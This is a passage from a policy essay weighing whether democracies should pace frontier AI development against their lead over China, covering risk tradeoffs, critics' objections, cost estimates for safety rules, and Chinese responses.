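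Pacing accepts a higher risk of defeat in return for a lower risk of uncontrolled AI. If a defeat has a 20% chance of being permanent, lowering the risk of uncontrolled AI by one percentage point justifies raising the risk of defeat by up to five. If every defeat would be permanent, it justifies an increase of at most one. People who are sure that defeat would be permanent therefore have the least reason to slow down, but even they should accept a delay that lowers the risk of uncontrolled AI by more than it raises the risk of defeat.

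Amodei's condition that democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead is meant to keep the extra risk of defeat close to zero. China is four to eight months behind, and each wait would use up two or three of those months. At two waits a year, the lead could run out in eight months to two years. The lead would probably last longer, because companies could keep improving their models in other ways and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy. But nobody knows the exact size of the lead, so a country that tries to use all of it may slow down too much.

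Opponents say any slowdown helps China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. The open-weight argument has little to do with permanence, since countries that build on Chinese models can switch later. The superintelligence argument is much more serious if a few months could decide who gains a decisive advantage. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also said a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China, though Amodei's plan is not a moratorium.

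Alexander replies to such objections that safety rules would barely reduce the American lead. He estimates that laws requiring tests and disclosure add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that outside audits and tracking of chips might add another 1%. When he wrote, the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equates to a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% increase in training costs would shorten the lead by three to six days. Selling China advanced chips could reduce the computing advantage to about twofold, which would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. Some safety rules might even protect the lead, since they make companies guard their models against theft.

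This is a good answer to people who oppose safety tests but favour chip sales. It does not apply to pacing, because a wait of 60 to 90 days is about ten to thirty times as long as the delay he had in mind.

A worldwide slowdown would avoid the problem. In November, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support one if it were global and verifiable and included China.

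China's government has shown little enthusiasm for Amodei's approach so far. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called his September essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to cut off its chips. Those aims do conflict, because the controls that protect the American lead also give China a reason to distrust any agreement that would preserve that lead. Even with these controls in place, the two governments set up a hotline in September for reporting AI incidents, though it cannot show either side whether the other has slowed down.
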